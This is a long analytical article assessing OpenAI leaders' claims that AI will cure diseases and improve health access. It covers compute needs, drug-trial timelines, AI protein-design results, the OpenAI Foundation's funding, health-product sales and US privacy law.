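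The tutoring figure can be checked. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. If the world has about 1.5 billion school and university students and each makes 50 queries a day, they would use about 25 gigawatt-hours a day, an average of roughly one gigawatt. A tutor that reasons at length or speaks by video might need ten times as much energy per exchange, which would bring the total to Altman's figure. No similar calculation exists for cancer, because nobody knows what computation would cure it, so presenting the two figures together makes the cancer figure look better founded than it is.

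It is also doubtful that the world would have to choose between tutoring and cancer research. Data centres can run one project after another, and Altman says that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. If that trend continues, scarce compute would only delay one of them.

OpenAI also has many other uses for its compute. In his next blog post, Altman launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, and in the one after that he wrote that people were generating far more video than OpenAI had expected. *Abundant Intelligence* calls increasing compute "the literal key to increasing revenue" and doesn't reserve any of the planned capacity for disease research.

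### Why biology is harder than mathematics

Altman based his October hope on AI's progress with difficult mathematics, and he expected similar methods to work in biology. OpenAI had already explained why the comparison is imperfect. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that people can often evaluate ideas in maths and physics without physical experiments, whereas in biology "progress runs through the lab", where experiments take time and money. OpenAI's answer is to connect models to automated laboratories. It built one with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, in which GPT-5 helped to cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. An automated lab can make some experiments cheaper, but it can't make a slow disease progress faster or replace tests in patients.

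Better scores on biology tests may not lead to better medicine. OpenAI trained a protein model, GPT-4b micro, for work with Retro Biosciences, a longevity company in which Altman has invested. Larger versions trained on more data improved predictably on protein benchmarks, but OpenAI warned that such computer tests are "often of limited value" because the gains may not carry over to real use. The same doubt applies to GPT-Rosalind. It scored 0.751 on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, against 0.732 for the general-purpose GPT-5.4, according to prg-sh (2026), a personal website.

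Simo thinks the main thing missing is data. She told Forlini that language models work so well because the internet already existed, but "we are missing the internet of biology." Medical records are too noisy to fill the gap and reveal too little about how the body works. She co-founded ChronicleBio to collect better data from people with complex chronic conditions, including POTS, which she has.

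Simo believes many trials fail because a diagnosis such as POTS describes a set of symptoms that several different diseases can cause. The immune system might drive the illness in one patient and the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, in another. A drug that helps one group in five will look useless if a company tests it on everyone with the diagnosis. ChronicleBio sorts patients by their biology and looks for existing drugs that suit each group. Simo said the company had already found five "sub-diseases" and would start testing existing drugs before the end of 2026.

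By August 2026 the company had raised $15 million and taken 890 blood samples from 709 patients in India and three US states. It had extracted 153 terabytes of data from the samples, which Forlini compared with the 45 terabytes used to train GPT-3.5. The comparison is flattering because the data describe only 709 people, though in great detail. Dividing them into five groups leaves about 140 people in each, and the groups will need to be confirmed in new patients before anyone can rely on them. To enlarge the dataset, ChronicleBio planned to open sign-ups on 11 August for home blood draws by partner companies. The test would be free for the first 250 people and cost $400 after that.

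Simo has a stake in this view, but it is plausible, and it weakens the argument in *Abundant Intelligence*. ChronicleBio uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and she says AI can analyse its data in minutes. If she is right, a few thousand more blood samples would help her patients more than another gigawatt of computing capacity.

### From a candidate to an approved drug

A discovery becomes a treatment only after a long series of tests. The figures below are rough averages. Cancer drugs generally fail more often.

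| Stage | What happens | Typical length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Researchers choose a target in the body, find a molecule that acts on it, and test it in cells and animals | 3 to 5 years | Very few |
| Phase 1 | A small trial, mainly of safety and dose | 1 to 2 years | About 5 in 10 |
| Phase 2 | A larger trial in patients, often the first good evidence of whether the drug works | 2 to 4 years | About 3 in 10 |
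| Phase 3 | A large trial against a placebo or an existing treatment | About 3 years | About 6 in 10 |
| Review | A regulator examines the evidence | About 1 year | About 9 in 10 |

Together, the stages take 10 to 15 years. Multiplying the shares from Phase 1 onwards gives a success rate of about 8%, or one drug for every 12 candidates that enter trials.

AI could shorten discovery the most, but even if it cut that stage to a few weeks, the remaining stages would still take seven to ten years. If a model found the candidate Altman hopes for in late 2028, and the drug was among the 8%, it would reach patients between about 2035 and 2038. Treating most diseases by 2035 would therefore require much faster trials, or many successes among drugs already in trials.

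Doctors made a similar objection when Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told investors that AI could cure cancer within a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that doctors and the German politician Karl Lauterbach called the timeline impossible. "Impossible" may be too strong, since Covid-19 vaccines reached emergency use within a year. But governments paid companies to run stages in parallel, and infections were common enough for trials to show results in months. A trial that has to find out whether a tumour returns after five years can't finish that quickly.

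The larger opportunity for AI may be to reduce failures. If better targets or better-chosen patients doubled the success rate in Phase 2, the overall rate would double too, to about one in six. Simo hopes to do this for chronic illness. AI could also save some time in every trial by helping to recruit patients and prepare documents for regulators.

### What AI has produced so far

OpenAI published its most relevant laboratory result on 24 November 2026, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. GPT-6.2 used reasoning and ordinary computer code to design small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins in the body. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Onava, a protein company, made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets.

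The results varied widely by target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each target, the success rate was about 28% for IL-17A and below 2% for TrkA.

Specialised software has done better. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) points out that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a protein-design model, reported a rate of 19%, though different targets make a direct comparison uncertain. GPT-6 models did better in a second experiment, which involved rewriting parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new versions of the binding loops in six nanobodies (small antibodies), 128, or 70%, attached to their target. It is impressive that a general-purpose model can do this work at all, but so far OpenAI has mostly matched a kind of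 tool that biologists already have.

Binding is an early requirement for this kind of drug. A protein that attaches to its target may also attach to others, break down in the blood, fail to change the disease or harm the patient, and researchers have to test for each of these separately. Companies already sell drugs that act on IL-17A, VEGF-A and PD-L1, so the experiment also didn't test whether AI can identify which protein to target, which is the harder problem for many untreatable diseases.

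Another company, Insilico Medicine, has taken a drug much further in development. It used AI to find rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, and in 2025 it published results from a Phase 2a trial in 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained a little lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost a little. The trial was too small and short to settle whether the drug works.

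Insilico chose rentosertib as its candidate in early 2021 after about 18 months of work, which is fast. It published the Phase 2a results more than four years later, and a drug at that stage still needs larger trials and a regulator's review. Rentosertib is good evidence that AI can help find a drug worth testing, but it also suggests that faster discovery shortens drug development by only a few years.

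### What the money is for

By July 2026 OpenAI was defending its infrastructure without mentioning disease. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), by Sarah Friar, who joined as chief financial officer in 2024, has nearly the same title as Altman's essay but makes a different argument. Friar argues that better models attract more customers, whose revenue pays for better models and cheaper service. She says OpenAI bases its investment decisions on evidence such as user growth, business commitments, revenue and how fully it uses its existing capacity, and aims to add capacity "against credible demand". Her closest reference to medicine is to a customer who wants a "scientific question answered".

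Demand is a more convincing reason to build data centres, because OpenAI can measure it and can't measure progress towards a cure for cancer. Altman also used this reason in Texas, in the same week as *Abundant Intelligence*, when he justified the building programme by a tenfold rise in ChatGPT use over 18 months, Fortune reported. He tends to make the cure claim when he speaks to the public, as he did in Michigan, where residents living beside the site were complaining about construction traffic and worrying about water. One told WXYZ that nobody was for the project "except for the companies".

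The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's business, has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for AI resilience, which means preparing society for the risks of AI. It has said it expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year, partly as an early instalment of that promise. Disease research would share this money with resilience work, community programmes and efforts to deal with AI's effects on employment and the economy. The plans for life sciences include Alzheimer's research and public datasets for health, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. The datasets would address the shortage that Simo describes.

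The Foundation has so far given out much less than it has promised. According to crypto.news, its grants totalled $7.6 million in 2024, and a 2026 round for Alzheimer's research came to $100 million. The Foundation awarded another $40.5 million in December 2025 and later announced $9.5 million more, but OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* says these grants go mainly to community organisations, some of which work on health. The Alzheimer's round is therefore the main identifiable sum for disease research. The Michigan campus alone will cost $56 billion according to Bridge Michigan, or $16 billion according to WXYZ, perhaps because the larger figure includes the computers. The larger figure is more than twice what the Foundation has promised for disease and AI resilience together, although several companies are involved in the campus.

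## The charge that the health case is marketing

A sceptic would say that OpenAI's leaders talk about health so much because almost everyone wants doctors to be able to cure cancer and almost nobody objects to a frightened patient getting a clear explanation. The company needs customers, investors, electricity, planning permission and favourable laws. Promising cures makes it harder for people to refuse the company these things, and the promise is easy to make because nobody can check it for years.

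The charge is that OpenAI's leaders overstate the benefits, that health is an unusually favorable example of the company's work, and that the health case serves the company's commercial and political interests. The complaint about interests is the easiest to prove, but it does the least to discredit the health case by itself, since drug companies also profit from drugs that work.

### Overstated benefits

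Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, made the complaint about exaggeration in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back on Dario Amodei* (Marcus, 2026), published in November 2026. He compared the medical promises of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to those of Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos collapsed in a fraud scandal. Marcus argued that cancer is more than one disease and will take more than a decade to eradicate. His objection applies almost as well to Altman's earlier prediction that AI would treat most diseases by 2035.

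The oncologist Sherene Loi, who is more measured, thinks comprehensive cures would require AI to become fundamentally better at reasoning independently and carrying out complex experiments, according to Khabar Agency's *سام ألتمان يرفض وعود شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعلاج السرطان* (2026). Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026) complains that the industry "keeps leaning on what AI supposedly will do". That criticism of the cure claim is fair, but it does not apply to the access claim, which is about what people do with ChatGPT now.

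In answer to the charge, Altman and Brockman both acknowledge that cures need clinical trials, and on access OpenAI points to its testing. At an OpenAI Forum event in January 2026, Gross said that doctors had spent five months trying to make ChatGPT for Healthcare fail before its launch. He then said that OpenAI had held itself to "external benchmarks", but his example was GDPval, which OpenAI created. He said its models beat experts in every health occupation on that benchmark. The host, James Hairston, who is responsible for OpenAI's health policy, said that "something like seven out of nine" health chats happen outside clinic hours, when the company's published figure is seven in ten. These are small slips in a live conversation, but both make the product look better than it is.

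### Cancer and Sora

OpenAI released its video app, Sora, a week after Altman published "Abundant Intelligence". A user on X contrasted Altman's request for enormous resources to cure cancer with his launch of "AI slop videos". Rohan Pandey, who had left OpenAI, used the launch to recruit for Periodic Labs, a start-up that applies AI to physical science. He invited people who didn't want to build an endless feed of AI videos.

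Altman replied to the post in October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI mostly needed capital for AI that can do science and that almost all its research effort went into AGI. He added that it was also nice to show people new products, "make them smile, and hopefully make some money given all that compute need". His answer is coherent, since a company can pay for research by selling entertainment, but the same reasoning would excuse almost any product.

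Altman later gave a different account on the podcast Invest Like the Best in July 2026. He said OpenAI had worried in early 2025 that revenue might not keep up with its purchases of computing power. It went into consumer and media products partly to have a use for its chips if that happened, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. He said this now sounded absurd because demand had grown so fast. "Abundant Intelligence" had warned of scarce compute. A company can be short of chips today and still fear a surplus later, but the public argument did not mention that fear.

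OpenAI has since given up Sora. Altman told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026 that the company had dropped some good products to concentrate on general intelligence, scientific discovery and infrastructure, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). Giving up a product answers the critics better than his reply on X did, but it doesn't show that the freed computing power went to medicine.

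Health's share of ChatGPT use depends on whether one counts users or messages. One in four regular users asks about health in a given week, and Fierce Healthcare calls health OpenAI's "biggest and fastest-growing use case". But *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, puts health, fitness, beauty and self-care together at 5.7% of messages on consumer plans, compared with about 10% for tutoring and teaching and about a quarter for help with writing. Both measures can be right, because many people ask an occasional health question but use ChatGPT mostly for other things. Rouch herself said that a lot of the health questions are like "I wanna lose 10 pounds at the new year".

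OpenAI's leaders also choose flattering examples within health. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI said that an updated model gave far fewer unsatisfactory answers in such conversations. Still, its leaders rarely mention these users when they give health as the example of AGI's benefits. When someone at the January event asked what emotional role AI should play, Rouch answered that the health product focuses on physical health and directs people elsewhere for emotional support. That limit is sensible for the product, but people in distress still talk to ChatGPT.

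### Sales to hospitals and insurers

OpenAI began selling ChatGPT for Healthcare in January 2026 with eight customers, including HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai, Boston Children's Hospital and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), according to CanHealth's *OpenAI makes major foray into the healthcare sector* (2026). In August Forbes reported that Altman was personally joining sales talks with leading US health systems, according to a summary on the Chinese finance site JRJ. The site labels the summary as AI-generated, so the details may be inaccurate. A chief executive's presence at such meetings would suggest that OpenAI takes the business seriously, but it would not show whether the product is good.

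OpenAI faces intense competition in health, and Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s growing healthcare footprint* lists Microsoft and Amazon among its rivals. The article also reports that OpenAI launched a product for clinicians and bought a health data start-up. In September OpenAI announced tools that let health organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records, as Broderick (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced agents that operate other software on a user's behalf. The announcement has a link to the sales team directly under its headline.

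CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna, is testing these agents with OpenAI, as are the insurer Cigna and the medical software companies Abridge and Ambience. According to Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, the work includes referrals and prior authorisations, the approvals insurers require before paying for some treatments. OpenAI's patient stories often feature someone using ChatGPT to fight an insurer's refusal, and Rouch told one about herself, but the company is now working with insurers as well. Faster approvals could be good for everyone, but if both sides simply produce more paperwork, OpenAI is paid by both and the patient may be no better off.

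### Records as a reason to stay

Connected medical records give people a reason to keep using ChatGPT. The headline of Goldman's report on the January launch called it a push to become a hub for personal health data. At the Forum event, Gross repeated Simo's phrase, calling the product a step towards a "personal super assistant" for every part of a user's life. He suggested using it for meal plans, exercise routines and holiday itineraries that fit a person's health needs.

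This would probably make ChatGPT more useful, but also harder to leave. Patients can download the same records again and give them to a rival, because US rules give people a right to their data, as Gross acknowledged when he credited years of bipartisan work on access. What ChatGPT has learned over months of conversation is harder to move. Rouch said ChatGPT could follow her "evolving situation" over time, which neither a search engine nor a single appointment could do. That ability helped her most, and it would also do the most to keep customers from leaving.

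### What OpenAI wants from governments

*AI as a Healthcare Ally*, the January report with OpenAI's usage figures, also previewed policy requests, including wider access to publicly funded medical data, new research and clinical infrastructure, and clearer federal rules for AI medical devices. Some of these changes would benefit outside researchers as well as OpenAI, which has large models to train and may one day want to sell a product that diagnoses disease.

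In July 2025, Altman called for a legal privilege for conversations with AI, similar to those that protect what people tell a doctor or lawyer. At the time, OpenAI was fighting a court order in a copyright lawsuit that required it to preserve users' chats. Users have good reason to want that protection, and it would also help OpenAI keep chat logs away from people who sue it.

State laws threaten the consumer product more directly. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. New York legislators have considered a bill that would make a chatbot's owner liable for advice that only a licensed professional may give. Read broadly, the bill might cover much of what ChatGPT does with a lab result. OpenAI stated its clearest position on state AI laws in March 2025, when it asked the White House for relief from them in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That request was about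 AI laws in general, so it isn't strong evidence of what OpenAI thinks about medical rules.

In October 2026, Altman used AI's benefits as a political argument against Anthropic's call for slower development. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, quotes him as saying the "world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, reports that the bad things were misuse, scams and hacks. This argument depends on the benefits being large, and cures are the largest that OpenAI's leaders usually mention. But slowing down would delay only future benefits, because a slower company could keep offering today's ChatGPT.

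### Rouch's story

The Forum event shows how hard it can be to separate testimony from promotion. Hairston interviewed Gross and Rouch the week after the product launches. When he asked how health products fit the company's mission, Rouch said she would speak as a patient rather than as an executive. According to OpenAI's transcript, she described help with clinical papers, lists of questions for specialists, insurance appeals, and talking to a three-year-old about cancer.

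There is no reason to doubt her. She said she checked what ChatGPT told her with her doctors, and that the product should not diagnose patients or replace doctors. She also said that the product team had listened to many patients and that hers was only one voice, which counts against the idea that this was a polished advertisement. The recording had 1,800 views, which would be low for a marketing campaign.

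But Rouch was OpenAI's head of marketing, speaking at an OpenAI event about a product the company had just launched. Her hospital, UCSF, was one of the product's first eight customers, and her oncologist there was working with OpenAI's science team. She mentioned the oncologist's work herself, and Gross named UCSF as a customer, so neither connection was hidden, but they do make her an unusual patient. All her doctors were interested in how she used ChatGPT, and the hospital was on the same street as her office. None of the speakers described a time when ChatGPT had been wrong.

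Rouch's sincerity counters the accusation that OpenAI's leaders don't believe what they say, but choosing whose story to put on stage was still a promotional decision.

### Promises that cost something

OpenAI can reply that a cynical company would not have given up so much. It gives consumers free health help, which uses expensive computing power. It has also promised to keep advertising out of ChatGPT Health, and it said at the January launch that it would not train its foundation models on conversations there, even though advertisers and model developers would value health data highly.

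Access stayed free with the wider launch in July, which Campbell (2026) covered in *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records*. Whether the other two promises still held in December 2026 is harder to confirm. Users would at least notice an advertisement, but nobody outside OpenAI can see what goes into a training run.

Keeping the advertising promise now also costs OpenAI more potential ad revenue. The company began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for US adults on its free and cheapest paid plans, after saying it would not show them near sensitive topics such as health. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had told the BBC in January that OpenAI's interest in advertising made it crucial to keep health data fully separate from what ChatGPT remembers of other conversations.

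The training promise covers only the health product. Millions of people were already asking ChatGPT about their health in ordinary chats, which OpenAI can use for training unless the user opts out. Simo uploaded her records to an ordinary chat before ChatGPT Health existed, and someone who uploads a scan report that way now can't assume that the promise applies.

### The gap in US privacy law

These promises matter more because the main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), doesn't cover consumer apps. It binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors who handle data for them. Whether it protects a record depends on who holds the record, however sensitive the contents are. HIPAA applies when a hospital uses ChatGPT for Healthcare, and AJMC (2026) notes that OpenAI designed its hospital products to support compliance.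 But it generally doesn't protect the copy if a patient sends the same record to ChatGPT at home.

Other laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their users, and it requires many health apps to tell people about a breach. In 2023 it penalised GoodRx, a prescription discount service, for sharing users' health information with Facebook and Google. Washington State also has its own consumer health data law. But the FTC mostly holds companies to promises they write themselves. When ChatGPT Health launched, Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said that OpenAI can change its terms unless a law sets limits.

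Changing its terms wouldn't let OpenAI do whatever it liked with data it had already collected, since the FTC has treated quiet retroactive changes as deceptive. But patients would still be relying on a regulator to notice. OpenAI could make its promises much more convincing by supporting a law that made them binding on every health chatbot, including its own.

### Amodei and Altman on curing cancer

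The accusation of marketing also comes from inside the industry. On 15 August 2026 Amodei wrote on X that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the tech industry, and that a glossy campaign wouldn't win them back. In the passage Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei called the promise that AI will cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and added that "most people think it is deceptive". He wrote that "actually curing cancer" would work, and included Anthropic among the companies that had not yet delivered.

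He continued to make the promise himself. In the same post he said that Anthropic was quickly expanding its work in biology and medicine and hoped for "first glimmers" within months, according to Govorit Moskva's *Глава Anthropic объяснил кризис доверия к искусственному интеллекту*. In November, three months after calling the promise a cliché, he used it in a video for Anthropic's share offering, telling investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as Constantin reported.

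About a week after Amodei's post, Altman told Senra that some people in AI effectively offer the world a cure for all disease and cheap goods in exchange for autonomy and power, "in the name of safety". He called this "a terrible sales pitch" and parodied it as a letter to "dear peasants". The New World took Amodei to be the target and countered by quoting Altman's own 2025 line about ten gigawatts and cancer.

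The quotation is embarrassing, but it doesn't show that Altman changed his mind about cures. He was objecting to a bargain in which a few people keep control of AI and everyone else receives gifts. In the same interview he named two great risks, that humans lose control of AI and that the effort to prevent this concentrates power in a few hands. He returned to the theme in the autumn with the podcaster Matthew Berman. According to Khabar Agency, he said he dislikes the standard answers about lower costs and medical breakthroughs because material comfort is no real gain if people can no longer make their own decisions. He was still hoping for a treatment candidate that October, and in December he was still predicting a huge acceleration of science.

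So Altman kept the forecast but stopped treating it as a sufficient reason to welcome AI. His emphasis had changed since "Abundant Intelligence", where possible cures were a main reason to build. The change also suits OpenAI, which sells AI to a very wide public and can present a more cautious rival as elitist. Fortune (2026) noted in August that both chief executives had softened their messages as their companies prepared to sell shares. Altman's description of the other side is unfair to Amodei, who offered no such bargain in his post and asked people to judge AI companies by results.

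### What the public thinks

Amodei gave no source for his statement that most people find the cancer promise deceptive, and the main polls on AI have covered different questions. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) cites the Pew Research Center's finding that half of US adults are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10% are more excited than concerned. This supports Amodei's view that the public is wary, but it doesn't measure what people think about cures.

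Responses to Pew's more specific questions suggest the opposite. In a survey published in April 2025, 44% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 23% for how people do their jobs. In another Pew survey that year, about two-thirds said AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines. People seem to like medical AI more than most other kinds, which also gives a company a good reason to talk about it.

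People can hope for new medicines and still distrust a company that promises them. KFF, a health policy organisation, found in 2024 that most US adults were not confident that health information from AI chatbots was accurate. Amodei may therefore be right about how people hear the promise, but to find out, pollsters would have to ask whether people believe AI companies that promise new medicines.

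He may also overestimate how much trust medical advances would earn. An OpenAI employee replied to his post that drug companies regularly deliver such advances and are still among the least trusted businesses. She wrote that people would judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying, openness, how they share the gains and who ends up with the power.
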